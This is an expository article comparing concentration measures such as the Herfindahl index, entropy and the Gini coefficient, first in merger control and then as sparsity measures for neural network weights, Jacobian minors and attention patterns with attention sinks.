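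The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* replaced the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest firms, with the Herfindahl index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares. With shares in per cent, the index runs from almost 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The Department objected that the four-firm share ignores how the top four divide their total and how the rest of the market is divided. For example, the four-firm share is 80 per cent both for five equal firms and for one firm with 65 per cent and seven with 5 per cent each, but the Herfindahl index is 2,000 for the first market and 4,400 for the second. The Department also wanted to give large firms more weight because this "probably accords with their relative importance in any collusive interaction". Poor data on very small firms barely affect the index, because their squared shares are tiny.

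### The current thresholds

Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence. When firms with percentage shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab, so a merger of firms with 20 and 5 per cent adds 200 points.

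The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and restored 1,800 in 2023, saying that it better reflects the law and the risks to competition. The FTC confirmed in February 2025, under a new administration, that the 2023 guidelines were in effect, and Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026* describes them as still shaping the agencies' reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) points out that the guidelines do not bind the courts.

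Two invented markets show how changing the measure can affect which market ranks as more concentrated. Market X has one firm with 44 per cent and seven with 8 per cent each. Market Y has five firms with 20 per cent each.

| Measure | X | Y | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 44% | 20% | X |
| Herfindahl index | 2,384 | 2,000 | X |
| Three-firm share | 60% | 60% | tie |
| Four-firm share | 68% | 80% | Y |
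| Shannon entropy | 1.78 | 1.61 | Y |
| Number of firms | 8 | 5 | Y |

Neither market majorizes the other, and their Hill numbers cross near order 1.46, between entropy and the Herfindahl index.

When measures disagree like this, the choice between them can determine which side of a legal threshold a market falls on. The Department's study of market data in 1982 found that an index of 1,800 corresponds roughly to a four-firm share of 70 per cent. Market X has an index above 1,800 but a four-firm share below 70 per cent. A market with four firms at 18 per cent and fourteen at 2 per cent has an index of 1,352, which is below 1,800, but a four-firm share of 72 per cent. The 2023 guidelines also allow the agencies to count the significant competitors instead, which the agencies consider most useful when a wide gap separates those competitors from smaller rivals.

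### Criteria for a measure of market concentration

Economists have tried to narrow the choice by listing properties that any good measure should have. Marshall Hall and Nicolaus Tideman proposed six in 1967. A measure should be a single number, it should depend on market shares, not market size, and it should rise when a firm gains sales from a smaller one. If every firm splits into k equal parts, the measure should fall to 1/k of its value. Among markets of equal-sized firms, it should be lower in those with more firms, and it should lie between 0 and 1. The splitting property is the inverse of the ecologists' replication principle. The Herfindahl index, computed from shares that add up to one, has all six properties, but entropy lacks the splitting property.

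Leslie Hannah and John Kay drew up another list ten years later. Hannah and Kay (1977), in *The Measurement of Concentration*, defined the process of concentration as an increase in the control of economic activity by large firms. The Economics Network's *Industry Concentration & the Hannah-Kay Axioms*, a teaching exercise, gives seven criteria and treats four as the more important:

- If one market's concentration curve lies everywhere above another's, the first market is more concentrated. (The curve plots the top-k share against k.)
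- Concentration rises when sales move from smaller firms to larger ones.
- It falls when a firm smaller than the average enters the market.
- It rises when firms merge.

The first criterion is majorization again. The other three are mostly special cases of it, because sales transfers, small entrants and mergers all produce a new curve that does not cross the old one. When two curves cross, as for X and Y, Hannah and Kay's ranking depends on the weight given to large and small firms.

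Hannah and Kay proposed a family of measures with an adjustable weight. Its general form, which Latreille and Mackley give in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*, is the sum of the market shares, each raised to the power α. Setting α = 2 gives the Herfindahl index. Hannah and Kay preferred to convert this sum into a "numbers equivalent", which is the Hill number of order α with firms in place of species. Market X has the equivalent of 5.9 equal firms at order 1 and 4.2 at order 2, while market Y has 5 at both. Economists and ecologists arrived at this formula within four years of each other, and both must choose a value for α.

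### Absolute and relative concentration

Suppose a market has three firms with shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the two smaller ones merge. The Herfindahl index rises from 3,750 to 5,000 and entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.69, so both show more concentration. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0, because the two remaining firms have equal shares.

Economists distinguish absolute concentration, which depends on both the number of firms and how unequal their market shares are, from relative concentration, which depends only on the inequality. Relative concentration is therefore zero for a hundred equal firms, for two equal firms and for a monopoly. The Herfindahl index, entropy and the Hannah-Kay family measure absolute concentration, and the Gini coefficient measures relative concentration.

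The Herfindahl index depends on both the inequality of firms' shares and the number of firms. When the shares add up to one, it equals (1 + CV²)/n, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the shares and n is the number of firms. In the example, the merger lowers the inequality factor, 1 + CV², from 1.125 to 1 but raises 1/n from one third to one half. The second change outweighs the first, so the index rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Bajo Rubio and Salas (1999) showed that a change in any Hannah-Kay index splits in this way into a change in inequality and a change in the number of firms.

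The Gini coefficient gives the wrong result because the merger shortens the list of firms. If the calculation keeps an empty third place for the firm that disappeared, the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and agrees with the other measures. Including empty places also corrects the comparison of X and Y. Y's coefficient is 0 when only the firms present are counted, below X's 0.315, but it rises to 0.375 when both markets are given eight places, making Y the more concentrated market.

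A related measure, the Rosenbluth index, includes the number of firms. It equals 1/(n(1 − G)), where G is the Gini coefficient among the n firms present, and the merger raises it from 0.40 to 0.50. The index is often named after Hall and Tideman, who also proposed it.

### A test on eleven hypothetical markets

In *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, a working paper for Economic Research Southern Africa, du Pisanie (2013) checked 18 measures against Hannah and Kay's four main criteria. The paradigm holds that a market's structure determines how firms behave, and that their behaviour determines how well the market serves society. Du Pisanie invented eleven markets and compared them in nine pairs, choosing the shares so that the concentration curves never crossed. The pairs represented changes such as a monopoly gaining a rival, the two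 smallest firms in a market merging, and six tiny firms entering a market.

The table counts how often some of the measures moved as the criteria require.

| Measure | As required | No change or undefined | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosenbluth index | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Horvath index | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-firm share | 6 | 3 | 0 |
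| Five-firm share | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance of log shares | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy divided by ln n | 4 | 2 | 3 |

These counts come from the paper's figures because its text omits some failures. For instance, when six firms with 1 per cent each enter a five-firm market, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.32 to 0.63, although the newcomers make the market less concentrated. The text lists only entropy divided by ln n as failing in this comparison.

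The last three measures in the table are relative. Dividing entropy by ln n, its maximum for n firms, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but removes the number of firms from the result. The Horvath index, which adds the largest share to a weighted sum of the other firms' squared shares, failed because it fell when one of two equal firms grew to 70 per cent of the market.

Du Pisanie concluded that researchers should drop the relative measures and the top-k shares. The case for dropping the top-k shares is weaker. They often failed to reflect a change, but they never moved in the wrong direction, so Hannah and Kay had judged that these shares performed "reasonably well".

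The Herfindahl index and entropy were certain to get perfect scores, because the majorization theorem guarantees that they agree on any markets whose curves do not cross. The test therefore identifies measures to avoid, but it can't help with markets X and Y, where two measures with perfect scores disagree.

Du Pisanie also recounts a dispute in which the choice of measure changed a finding about real firms. F. C. Fourie and M. R. Smit reported in 1989, using the Gini coefficient, that concentration in South African manufacturing tended to rise between 1972 and 1982. D. F. Leach reworked the figures for 1972 to 1985 and found no trend towards concentration in the number of firms needed to reach 80 per cent of sales, and a fall in the Rosenbluth index. The Gini coefficient can rise while the Rosenbluth index falls if the number of firms is growing, because small new firms make a market more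 unequal but less concentrated.

Fourie replied in 1996 that the Rosenbluth index gives far too much weight to small firms, whose numbers can grow without weakening the two or three that dominate. The four criteria don't settle which firms matter. Du Pisanie suspects that the Gini coefficient survived mainly because statistical offices keep the figures of individual firms secret and researchers can calculate the coefficient from grouped data.

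### Theories of harm

Kwoka thought that no list of criteria could settle the choice, because a measure is useful only to the extent that it captures what matters for competition. He took this standard from the economist George Stigler, who thought the purpose of a concentration measure was to predict how far prices depart from the competitive level. Atkinson similarly demanded that an inequality measure rest on an explicit welfare function. In merger control, a theory of how firms set prices takes the place of the welfare function.

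One such theory leads straight to the Herfindahl index. In Cournot competition, firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. An extra unit brings a firm the market price P, but it also lowers the price of everything the firm already sells, and this loss is greater for a larger firm. A firm with unit cost cᵢ and market share sᵢ therefore stops expanding when

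(P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ/ε

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The left side is the firm's margin. Weighting each margin by the firm's share and adding up gives

average margin = Σ sᵢ²/ε

which is the Herfindahl index divided by the elasticity. The square comes from the model: one factor of sᵢ is the firm's margin, and the other is its weight in the average. If the elasticity is 2, the average margin is 11.9 per cent in market X and 10 per cent in market Y.

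The model also shows why the Gini coefficient is misleading for the merger of the two 25 per cent firms. With an elasticity of 2 and unchanged costs, the merged firm cuts its output and the price rises by 8 per cent. Its rival expands to 62 per cent of the market, leaving the merged firm with 38 per cent, instead of 50 per cent each. The Herfindahl index ends at 5,266, above the 5,000 that regulators would calculate by adding the old shares together. The Gini coefficient is 0.12, still lower than before the merger, although buyers pay more.

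But other theories of pricing favour other measures. Suppose that the four largest firms in a market act as a cartel and the rest accept whatever price results. The cartel's margin is then

S/(ε + (1 − S)η)

where S is the four-firm share and η is the percentage by which the other firms raise their output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 2 and η is 1, the cartel's margin is 29 per cent in market X and 36 per cent in market Y. Market Y is now the more worrying one, and the four-firm share is the right measure. The ranking of X and Y thus depends on whether the firms act separately or the top four act together.

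The 1982 guidelines focused mainly on collusion. Scheffman, Coate and Silvia, in *20 Years of Merger Guidelines Enforcement at the FTC*, trace the appeal of the Herfindahl index to Stigler's theory of oligopoly, on which the guidelines based their analysis of collusion. The Department added a separate rule for dominant firms, since collusion matters little to a firm that can raise prices alone. If the leading firm had at least 35 per cent of the market and was about twice as large as the next firm, the Department was likely to challenge its purchase of any rival with at least 1 per cent. When a leader with 44 per cent buys a rival with 1 per cent, the index rises by only 88 points, too few for the presumption in the 2023 guidelines.

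Scheffman and colleagues think the index probably errs in the opposite direction, exaggerating the harm when a large firm buys a very small one, unless the small firm is an unusually aggressive competitor or has plenty of cheap spare capacity. A firm with 30 per cent of the market that buys one with 2 per cent adds 120 points to the index, almost as many as a merger of two firms with 8 per cent each.

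A more basic objection is that high concentration may be a sign of efficiency, which the Cournot model itself allows for. If market Y has an elasticity of 2 and one of its five equal firms cuts its costs by 10 per cent, that firm's share grows to 35 per cent, the Herfindahl index rises from 2,000 to 2,270, and the average margin rises from 10 to 11.3 per cent. The index correctly tracks the rise in margins, but buyers are better off because the price falls by 2 per cent.

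For the same reason, a correlation between concentration and profits is weak evidence of harm. *Price Concentration Studies* quotes Paul Calem and Gerald Carlino, who noted in 1991 that studies of prices avoid the problem, because lower costs would explain high profits but not high prices. It also quotes a passage saying that prices rise with concentration whether researchers measure it by the four-firm share, the Herfindahl index or the number of firms. If so, the choice of measure made little difference to that finding, which therefore gives little reason to prefer one of the three. Kwoka reviewed the theory and the statistical studies of his time and found no grounds in either for preferring the Herfindahl index.

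## Sparsity criteria and networks of different width

Signal-processing engineers call a list of numbers sparse when a few entries hold most of the total, so their sparsity measures also measure concentration. Like Hannah and Kay in economics, they have tried to choose among measures by listing the properties a good one should have. Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, and only the Gini coefficient met all six. Four of the criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality, and their names still refer to wealth.

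Neural network researchers apply these measures to lists of weights or activations. The length of these lists usually depends on the network's width (the number of units in a layer), so the criteria about length matter most.

### The six criteria

Each criterion describes a change to a list and how that change should affect the list's sparsity. The examples below all start from (0, 1, 3, 5), which has a Gini coefficient of 0.47.

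- Robin Hood: moving part of a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity, as long as the larger entry stays larger. (0, 2, 3, 4) scores 0.36.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged. (0, 2, 6, 10) scores 0.47.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless the entries are all equal. (1, 2, 4, 6) scores 0.33.
- Cloning: joining a list to a copy of itself leaves sparsity unchanged. (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) scores 0.47.
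- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, increasing it further raises sparsity. (0, 1, 3, 20) scores 0.65.
- Babies: adding an empty entry raises sparsity. (0, 0, 1, 3, 5) scores 0.58.

Three of the six criteria, Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, imply the other three. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that if it satisfies Cloning too, it also satisfies Babies. Rising Tide follows from Robin Hood and Scaling as well, because adding a constant to every entry and then rescaling to the old total moves every entry towards the average, which a series of Robin Hood transfers can also do.

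### Which measures meet them

In the table, a lower L1 norm, L0 or entropy counts as greater sparsity. Entropy is computed from each entry's share of the total.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| L0 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shannon entropy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
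| Hoyer measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' magnitudes. Halving every activation halves the norm, even though the total is still distributed just as unevenly among the entries. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), a study of language models, therefore uses the L1 norm only to compare activations from the same model, layer and token position, and reports the Hoyer measure and the Gini coefficient alongside it.

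L0 counts the non-zero entries and ignores their sizes. In Hurley and Rickard's table, it also meets the Babies criterion, but only because they count the zero entries instead. Adding a zero raises that count but doesn't change the number of non-zero entries.

Their table also differs from the one above in showing that entropy fails every criterion. They reversed most other measures so that higher means sparser, but they list entropy with the sign that makes it rise as a list becomes more even. Their formula also uses squared entries, which can break the transfer principle. For example, changing (0, 3, 6) to (1, 2, 6) is a Robin Hood transfer, yet the entropy of the squared entries' shares falls from 0.50 to 0.43, as if the list had become more concentrated. This happens because the transfer shrinks the sum of squares, so the largest entry's share grows. Researchers who compute entropy from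 the squares of activations, or their "energy", can therefore break the transfer principle, even though entropy computed from the unsquared entries obeys it.

The Hoyer measure for a list of n entries is

(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. It fails only Cloning: the score of (0, 1, 3, 5) is 0.48, and that of the doubled list is 0.37. (Strictly, a list with one non-zero entry already scores 1, so Babies cannot raise it further.)

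The Gini coefficient satisfies Cloning. Its formula divides the sum of the absolute differences between entries by n and by the total of the entries. Duplicating the list multiplies the sum of differences by four and doubles both n and the total, so the coefficient stays the same.

Hurley and Rickard also thought it would be useful for a measure to run from 0 for the least sparse list to 1 for the sparsest. But no measure that meets Robin Hood and Cloning can give every list with a single non-zero entry a score of 1. If it did, (1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) would both score 1, but Cloning requires (1, 0, 1, 0) to score the same as (1, 0), and Robin Hood requires it to score less than (2, 0, 0, 0). The Gini coefficient avoids the conflict because its maximum for a list of n entries is 1 − 1/n, which only approaches 1 as the list grows.

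### Other measures that pass

The Gini coefficient was the only one of the fifteen to meet all six criteria, but other measures do too. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proposed the PQ Index, which in its simplest form is

1 − (L1/L2)/√n

The 2009 journal version of Hurley and Rickard's paper already contained a proof for a similar measure. The Hoyer measure is this index multiplied by √n/(√n − 1). That factor stretches the scale to reach 1, but it also makes the Hoyer measure fail Cloning. For long lists the factor is close to 1, so the failure is slight.

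Entropy also passes if it is measured as the shortfall from its maximum, ln n − H. Repeating every entry in a list adds ln 2 to both terms and leaves the difference unchanged, while adding a zero raises only ln n and so increases the difference. Economists call this quantity the Theil index. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) confirms that it meets five of the criteria but marks it as failing the Bill Gates criterion. That can't be right, because Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates. The paper's counterexample increases an entry that is still smaller than the other one, but the criterion applies only once the entry is large enough.

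Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, prove that a family of measures meets all six criteria. The measure of order p adds up the differences between pairs of entries, each raised to the power p, and divides by n times the sum of the entries, each raised to the same power. Order 1 is the Gini coefficient. Order 2 is one minus N(2)/n, where N(2) is the Hill number of order 2. When they used the family to reconstruct compressed signals, the best order depended on the type of data and how sparse it was.

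These measures can still disagree. The attention patterns A = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and B = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) tie on the Gini coefficient, but A is sparser by the order-2 member of the family (0.50 to 0.40) and B is sparser by the shortfall of entropy (0.51 to 0.38). Like the economists' criteria, these six do not determine which pattern is sparser in such cases.

### Duplicate units and dead units

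Cloning contradicts the replication principle in ecology, under which doubling the species doubles the diversity. Repeating the list (0, 1, 3, 5) once raises its effective number of order 2 from 2.3 to 4.6. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial" but defend it by arguing that if the entries all come from one distribution, the measure should approach a fixed value as the list gets longer. In their test with numbers drawn from a Poisson distribution, only the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis did.

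In a neural network, Cloning and Babies correspond to two ways of widening a layer without changing the network's output. An engineer can replace every unit with two identical copies and halve the weights on their outgoing connections. This clones the list of activations, so the Gini coefficient stays the same but every effective number doubles. The engineer can instead add dead units, which never activate. This raises the Gini coefficient but does not change effective numbers of positive order.

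Ideally, a measure would ignore both changes, since the network computes the same function throughout. But no measure can do so and also meet Robin Hood and Scaling, because Cloning would then force it to meet Babies. The proof is easy to follow for the list (1, 1):

1. Three copies of the list give (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which by Cloning is as sparse as (1, 1).
2. Emptying the last two entries and sharing their contents among the others gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). This reverses Robin Hood, so sparsity rises.
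3. Dividing by 1.5 gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which is two copies of (1, 1, 0).

Under a relative measure, the added zero makes (1, 1, 0) sparser than (1, 1). The researcher has to decide whether the score should stay the same when units are duplicated or when dead units are added. Economists make the same choice between relative and absolute concentration, respectively.

A relative measure suits questions about the fraction of a network in use. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) studies how many activations in the feedforward layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models can be set to zero. Its method keeps the fewest entries of each activation vector whose magnitudes add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The "critical sparsity" is the largest fraction of zeros at which the model retains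 at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy, and it tends to rise with model size. The computation these layers need falls roughly in line with the fraction of zeros, so that fraction is the right quantity to measure when the aim is to save computation.

An absolute count of active units suits questions about how many units someone would have to examine to explain an output, and it could reverse the trend. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units tolerates 60 per cent zeros and a layer of 4,000 tolerates 75 per cent. The larger layer has a smaller fraction of active units, but it needs 1,000 of them, while the smaller layer needs 400.

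Pruning, which deletes a network's least important weights, also shortens the list. Diao and colleagues wanted a measure that meets Cloning so that they could compare networks before and after pruning. They found that the PQ Index first falls as pruning removes redundant weights, then rises, and falls again when the network collapses. But deleting weights that are exactly zero lowers any measure that meets Babies, even though the network still computes the same function. Deleting the two smallest entries of (0, 1, 3, 5) lowers the PQ Index from 0.24 to 0.03, which means less concentration, but lowers the effective number of order 2 from 2.3 to 1.9, which means more concentration. Diao and colleagues retrain the network between rounds of pruning, so deletion may not account for all of the first fall in the PQ Index.

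### The participation ratio

In *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026) addressed the problem of width in small networks with one hidden layer. They measured how strongly a network's sensitivity to its inputs is concentrated in a few combinations of hidden units.

The starting point is the Jacobian, a table of how much each hidden unit responds to a small change in each input. A minor of size k is the determinant of the k × k block for a group of k hidden units and k inputs, and it measures how much those units stretch or shrink a small volume of inputs. With three inputs, there is one minor of size 3 for every set of three hidden units, so a network with 8 hidden units has 56 and one with 32 has 4,960.

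The interest in minors comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which builds any continuous function of several variables from functions of one variable. In that construction many rows of the Jacobian are zero. Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, asked whether ordinary networks develop a similar pattern during training. One of their measures was the participation ratio,

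L1/L2

computed over the magnitudes of all minors of a given size. A lower ratio means more concentration. If one minor is non-zero, the ratio is 1. If all n minors have the same magnitude a, L1 is na and L2 is √n × a, so the ratio reaches its ceiling of √n. For minors of size 3, the ceiling is 7.5 at width 8 and 70.4 at width 32.

The participation ratio is the square root of the Hill number of order 2, so it ranks lists as the Herfindahl index does. Hurley and Rickard included its reciprocal, L2/L1, among their fifteen measures and marked it as failing Rising Tide. But L2/L1 must pass, because it ranks lists of equal length the same way as the Hoyer measure, which passes.

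Fernández and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented networks. One has two minors, both equal to 1. The other has sixteen, of which two equal 1 and the rest are zero. Both networks have a participation ratio of √2, or about 1.41, although the magnitude is spread evenly across all the minors in the first and confined to an eighth of them in the second. They regard this as a fundamental limitation, but it is a limitation only for relative questions, because the ratio correctly implies an effective number of two minors in both networks.

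Their alternative divides the Rényi entropy of order α by its maximum:

1 − H_α / ln n

This measure is 0 when all the minors are equal in magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero, whatever the network's width. The two invented networks score 0 and 0.75. At order 1, the measure equals one minus the normalised entropy that du Pisanie rejected for markets.

The measure's top score is always 1, so it cannot satisfy the Cloning criterion. If the network with 2 active minors out of 16 is doubled to 4 out of 32, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.60, while its PQ Index stays at 0.65. Dividing by ln n is only one way to adjust for width, and it gives different results from the PQ Index or the shortfall of entropy.

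### Networks trained on the XOR task

Fernández and colleagues trained networks on a continuous version of XOR, a task whose answer depends on all the inputs jointly. The target is the product of sin(πx) over three inputs between −1 and 1. They trained networks of width 8 and 32 from four random starts each, using 500 passes through 4,096 training points. On test data, the narrow networks explained 60 per cent of the variance on average and the wide ones 93 per cent.

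Training increased concentration at both widths, for minors of every size and at all four orders tested (1/2, 1, 2 and infinity). Order 0 would have been useless, because no minor was exactly zero. In the wide networks, mean concentration for minors of size 3 began to rise while the predictions were still no better than predicting a constant. It peaked between passes 210 and 240, then declined slightly even though accuracy kept improving. The choice of order does not affect any of these findings about a single width.

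Comparisons between networks of different width are less reliable. The table gives averages for minors of size 3. The PQ Index in the last row is calculated from the published participation ratios and their maximum possible values.

| Measure | Width 8, before training | Width 32, before training | Width 8, after training | Width 32, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio (lower = more concentrated) | 4.56 | 42.17 | 2.99 | 4.94 |
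| Normalised Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Normalised Rényi, order 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Normalised Rényi, order 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Normalised Rényi, order infinity | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| PQ Index | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

After training, the narrow networks are more concentrated when measured by the participation ratio, but the wide ones are more concentrated when measured by the normalised measure at any of the four orders. The same reversal occurs for minors of sizes 1 and 2. Changing the order does not reverse the result. Undoing the division by ln n gives the plain Rényi entropies, which are lower for the narrow networks at every order, so these networks are again the more concentrated ones.

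Both rankings describe the networks correctly. At order 2, the typical effective number is about 9 minors out of 56 in the narrow networks and about 22 out of 4,960 in the wide ones. The wide networks use more minors but a far smaller fraction of them. The choice of measure affects any claim that links concentration to performance, because the wide networks are also more accurate. Across these two widths, the more accurate networks are less concentrated by the participation ratio but more concentrated by the normalised measure.

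Freedman and Mulligan had instead adjusted for width by dividing each trained network's participation ratio by its value before training. Based on the averages in the table, the ratio falls to 66 per cent of its starting value at width 8 and to 12 per cent at width 32. This also suggests that the wide networks are sparser, but, as Fernández and colleagues object, it measures the change during training and not the final state.

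Normalisation also matters before training. The normalised measure of order 2 is twice as high for the narrow networks as for the wide ones, but the PQ Index is almost the same for both. All the networks start from random weights generated by the same method, so there is little reason to expect a large difference in relative concentration. Most of the difference at order 2 comes from dividing by ln n. Entropy falls short of its maximum by about 1.03 at both widths. Dividing this shortfall by ln 56 (4.03) gives 0.26 for the narrow networks, and dividing it by ln 4,960 (8.51) gives 0.12 for the wide ones.

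Without dividing by ln n, the order changes which networks look more concentrated before training. The shortfall is larger for the narrow networks at order 1/2 (0.38 versus 0.33) and at order 1 (0.66 versus 0.61). The two widths are nearly equal at order 2, and the shortfall is larger for the wide networks at order infinity (2.72 versus 1.85). Dividing by ln n roughly halves the wide networks' scores relative to the narrow ones, so the narrow networks look more concentrated at every order.

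## Attention heads and the first token

Attention weights also come in lists of different lengths, because each token can attend to one more position than the token before it. For every token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and each earlier one. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head then outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore gives each head 1,000 lists of weights, one per query, and any single figure for the head's sharpness is a summary of all of them.

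Researchers usually compute the Shannon entropy of each row and average it over queries and heads. Some also divide by the logarithm of the number of positions, so the result runs from 0 to 1. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, did this for small image classifiers, whose tokens are patches of the image. They first removed the classification token, which has no position in the image, and rescaled the other weights to add up to one. Dividing by ln 64 could not change any ranking because all their images had 64 patches, but this kind of division can change rankings in text, where rows differ in length.

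### A head with an attention sink

In language models, attention sinks also need separate treatment. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws much attention whatever its content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found in *Contribution Weights* that the first token receives 71 per cent of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, heads and queries. In a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, it receives 63 per cent.

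Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its weight on the first of 1,001 tokens and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,000. Another head spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens and gives the rest no weight. The table compares the two heads and also shows what happens if the text grows to 10,001 tokens while the first token keeps its share of 0.6.

| Measure | Sink head, 1,001 tokens | Sink head, 10,001 tokens | Ten-token head, 1,001 tokens | Ten-token head, 10,001 tokens |
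|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, order 1 | 31 | 78 | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy divided by ln n | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ten-token head is more concentrated than the sink head by entropy and the Gini coefficient, but less concentrated by the Herfindahl index. At 1,001 tokens, the Hill numbers of the two heads cross near order 1.2, just above entropy's order of 1. Neither head majorizes the other, because the sink head has the larger top-k share up to k = 6 and the ten-token head has the larger share from k = 7 until both reach 100%.

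A simple formula shows how the sink affects entropy. If the sink has share s and the other weights, rescaled to add up to one, have entropy H_rest, then the entropy of the whole row is

H = h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest

where h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. It never exceeds 0.69. For the sink head at 1,001 tokens, h(0.6) is 0.67 and the other term is 0.4 × ln 1,000, or 2.76. Most of the entropy therefore comes from 1,000 tokens that each hold 0.04 per cent of the weight.

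The Herfindahl index splits in the same way, but with squares:

Σ pᵢ² = s² + (1 − s)² × (Herfindahl index of the rest)

The average sink share in LLaMA-3.1-8B is 0.708. At that share, the first term is 0.50 and the second is at most 0.09, so the effective number of order 2 must lie between 1.7 and 2.0, however the head distributes its remaining attention. When a row has a strong sink, its effective number of order 2 depends almost entirely on the size of the sink, while the effective number of order 1 also depends on how the remaining attention is spread.

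### Whether attention disperses with length

In the table, the apparent effect of a longer text on the sink head depends on the measure. The effective number of order 1 rises from 31 to 78, so attention seems to disperse. The effective number of order 2 and the Gini coefficient hardly change. Entropy divided by ln n falls slightly, so attention seems to become sharper. The formula explains the first and last results, because making the text ten times longer adds 0.4 × ln 10 to the entropy but ln 10 to its maximum.

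All of this assumes that the sink keeps its share of attention as the context grows. In a softmax, this requires its score to rise relative to the others. To hold a share of 0.6, the sink needs 1,500 times the weight of any other token at 1,001 tokens and 15,000 times at 10,001, so its lead in raw score must grow by ln 10, or about 2.3.

If the scores instead stay the same, the sink's share falls to 0.13. The effective number rises from 31 to about 4,430 at order 1 and from 2.8 to 59 at order 2, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The shorter row majorizes the longer one, so no measure that obeys the transfer principle and ignores empty positions can show the head becoming sharper.

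The claim that attention disperses with length therefore holds whatever the measure for a head whose scores do not adapt to length, but it depends on the measure for a head that keeps much of its attention on the sink as length grows. The sink's share of attention at each length would distinguish the two cases, which rising entropy alone cannot do.

### Entropy without the first token

Cunningham and Muça Cirone computed mean entropy with and without the first token, using text from educational web pages. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. The exponentials of these figures give the equivalent numbers of equally weighted tokens, about 3.4 and 13.6, so removing one token makes the typical row look four times as diffuse. For a sink share of 0.708 and a remaining entropy of 2.61, the formula gives 1.37 for the whole row, close to the reported 1.21. The reported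 value is somewhat lower at least partly because the sink's share varies between rows and h(s) is largest for shares near one half.

Leaving out the first token also reversed a comparison between ways of weighting tokens. An attention weight is only one factor in a token's effect on a head's output, because the value vectors differ in length and direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone defined a token's contribution weight as

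attention weight × (length of the value vector / length of the output) × cosine of the angle between the two vectors

Here, "output" means the combined output of all heads in the attention layer. Contribution weights sum to one across a layer's tokens and heads, but some are negative because a value vector can point against the output. To compute entropy, the study took the absolute values of the weights in each row and rescaled them. It also tested an intermediate version that multiplies attention by the value vector's length and ignores its direction.

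| Weighting in LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mean entropy with first token | Mean entropy without first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contribution | 1.79 | 2.27 |

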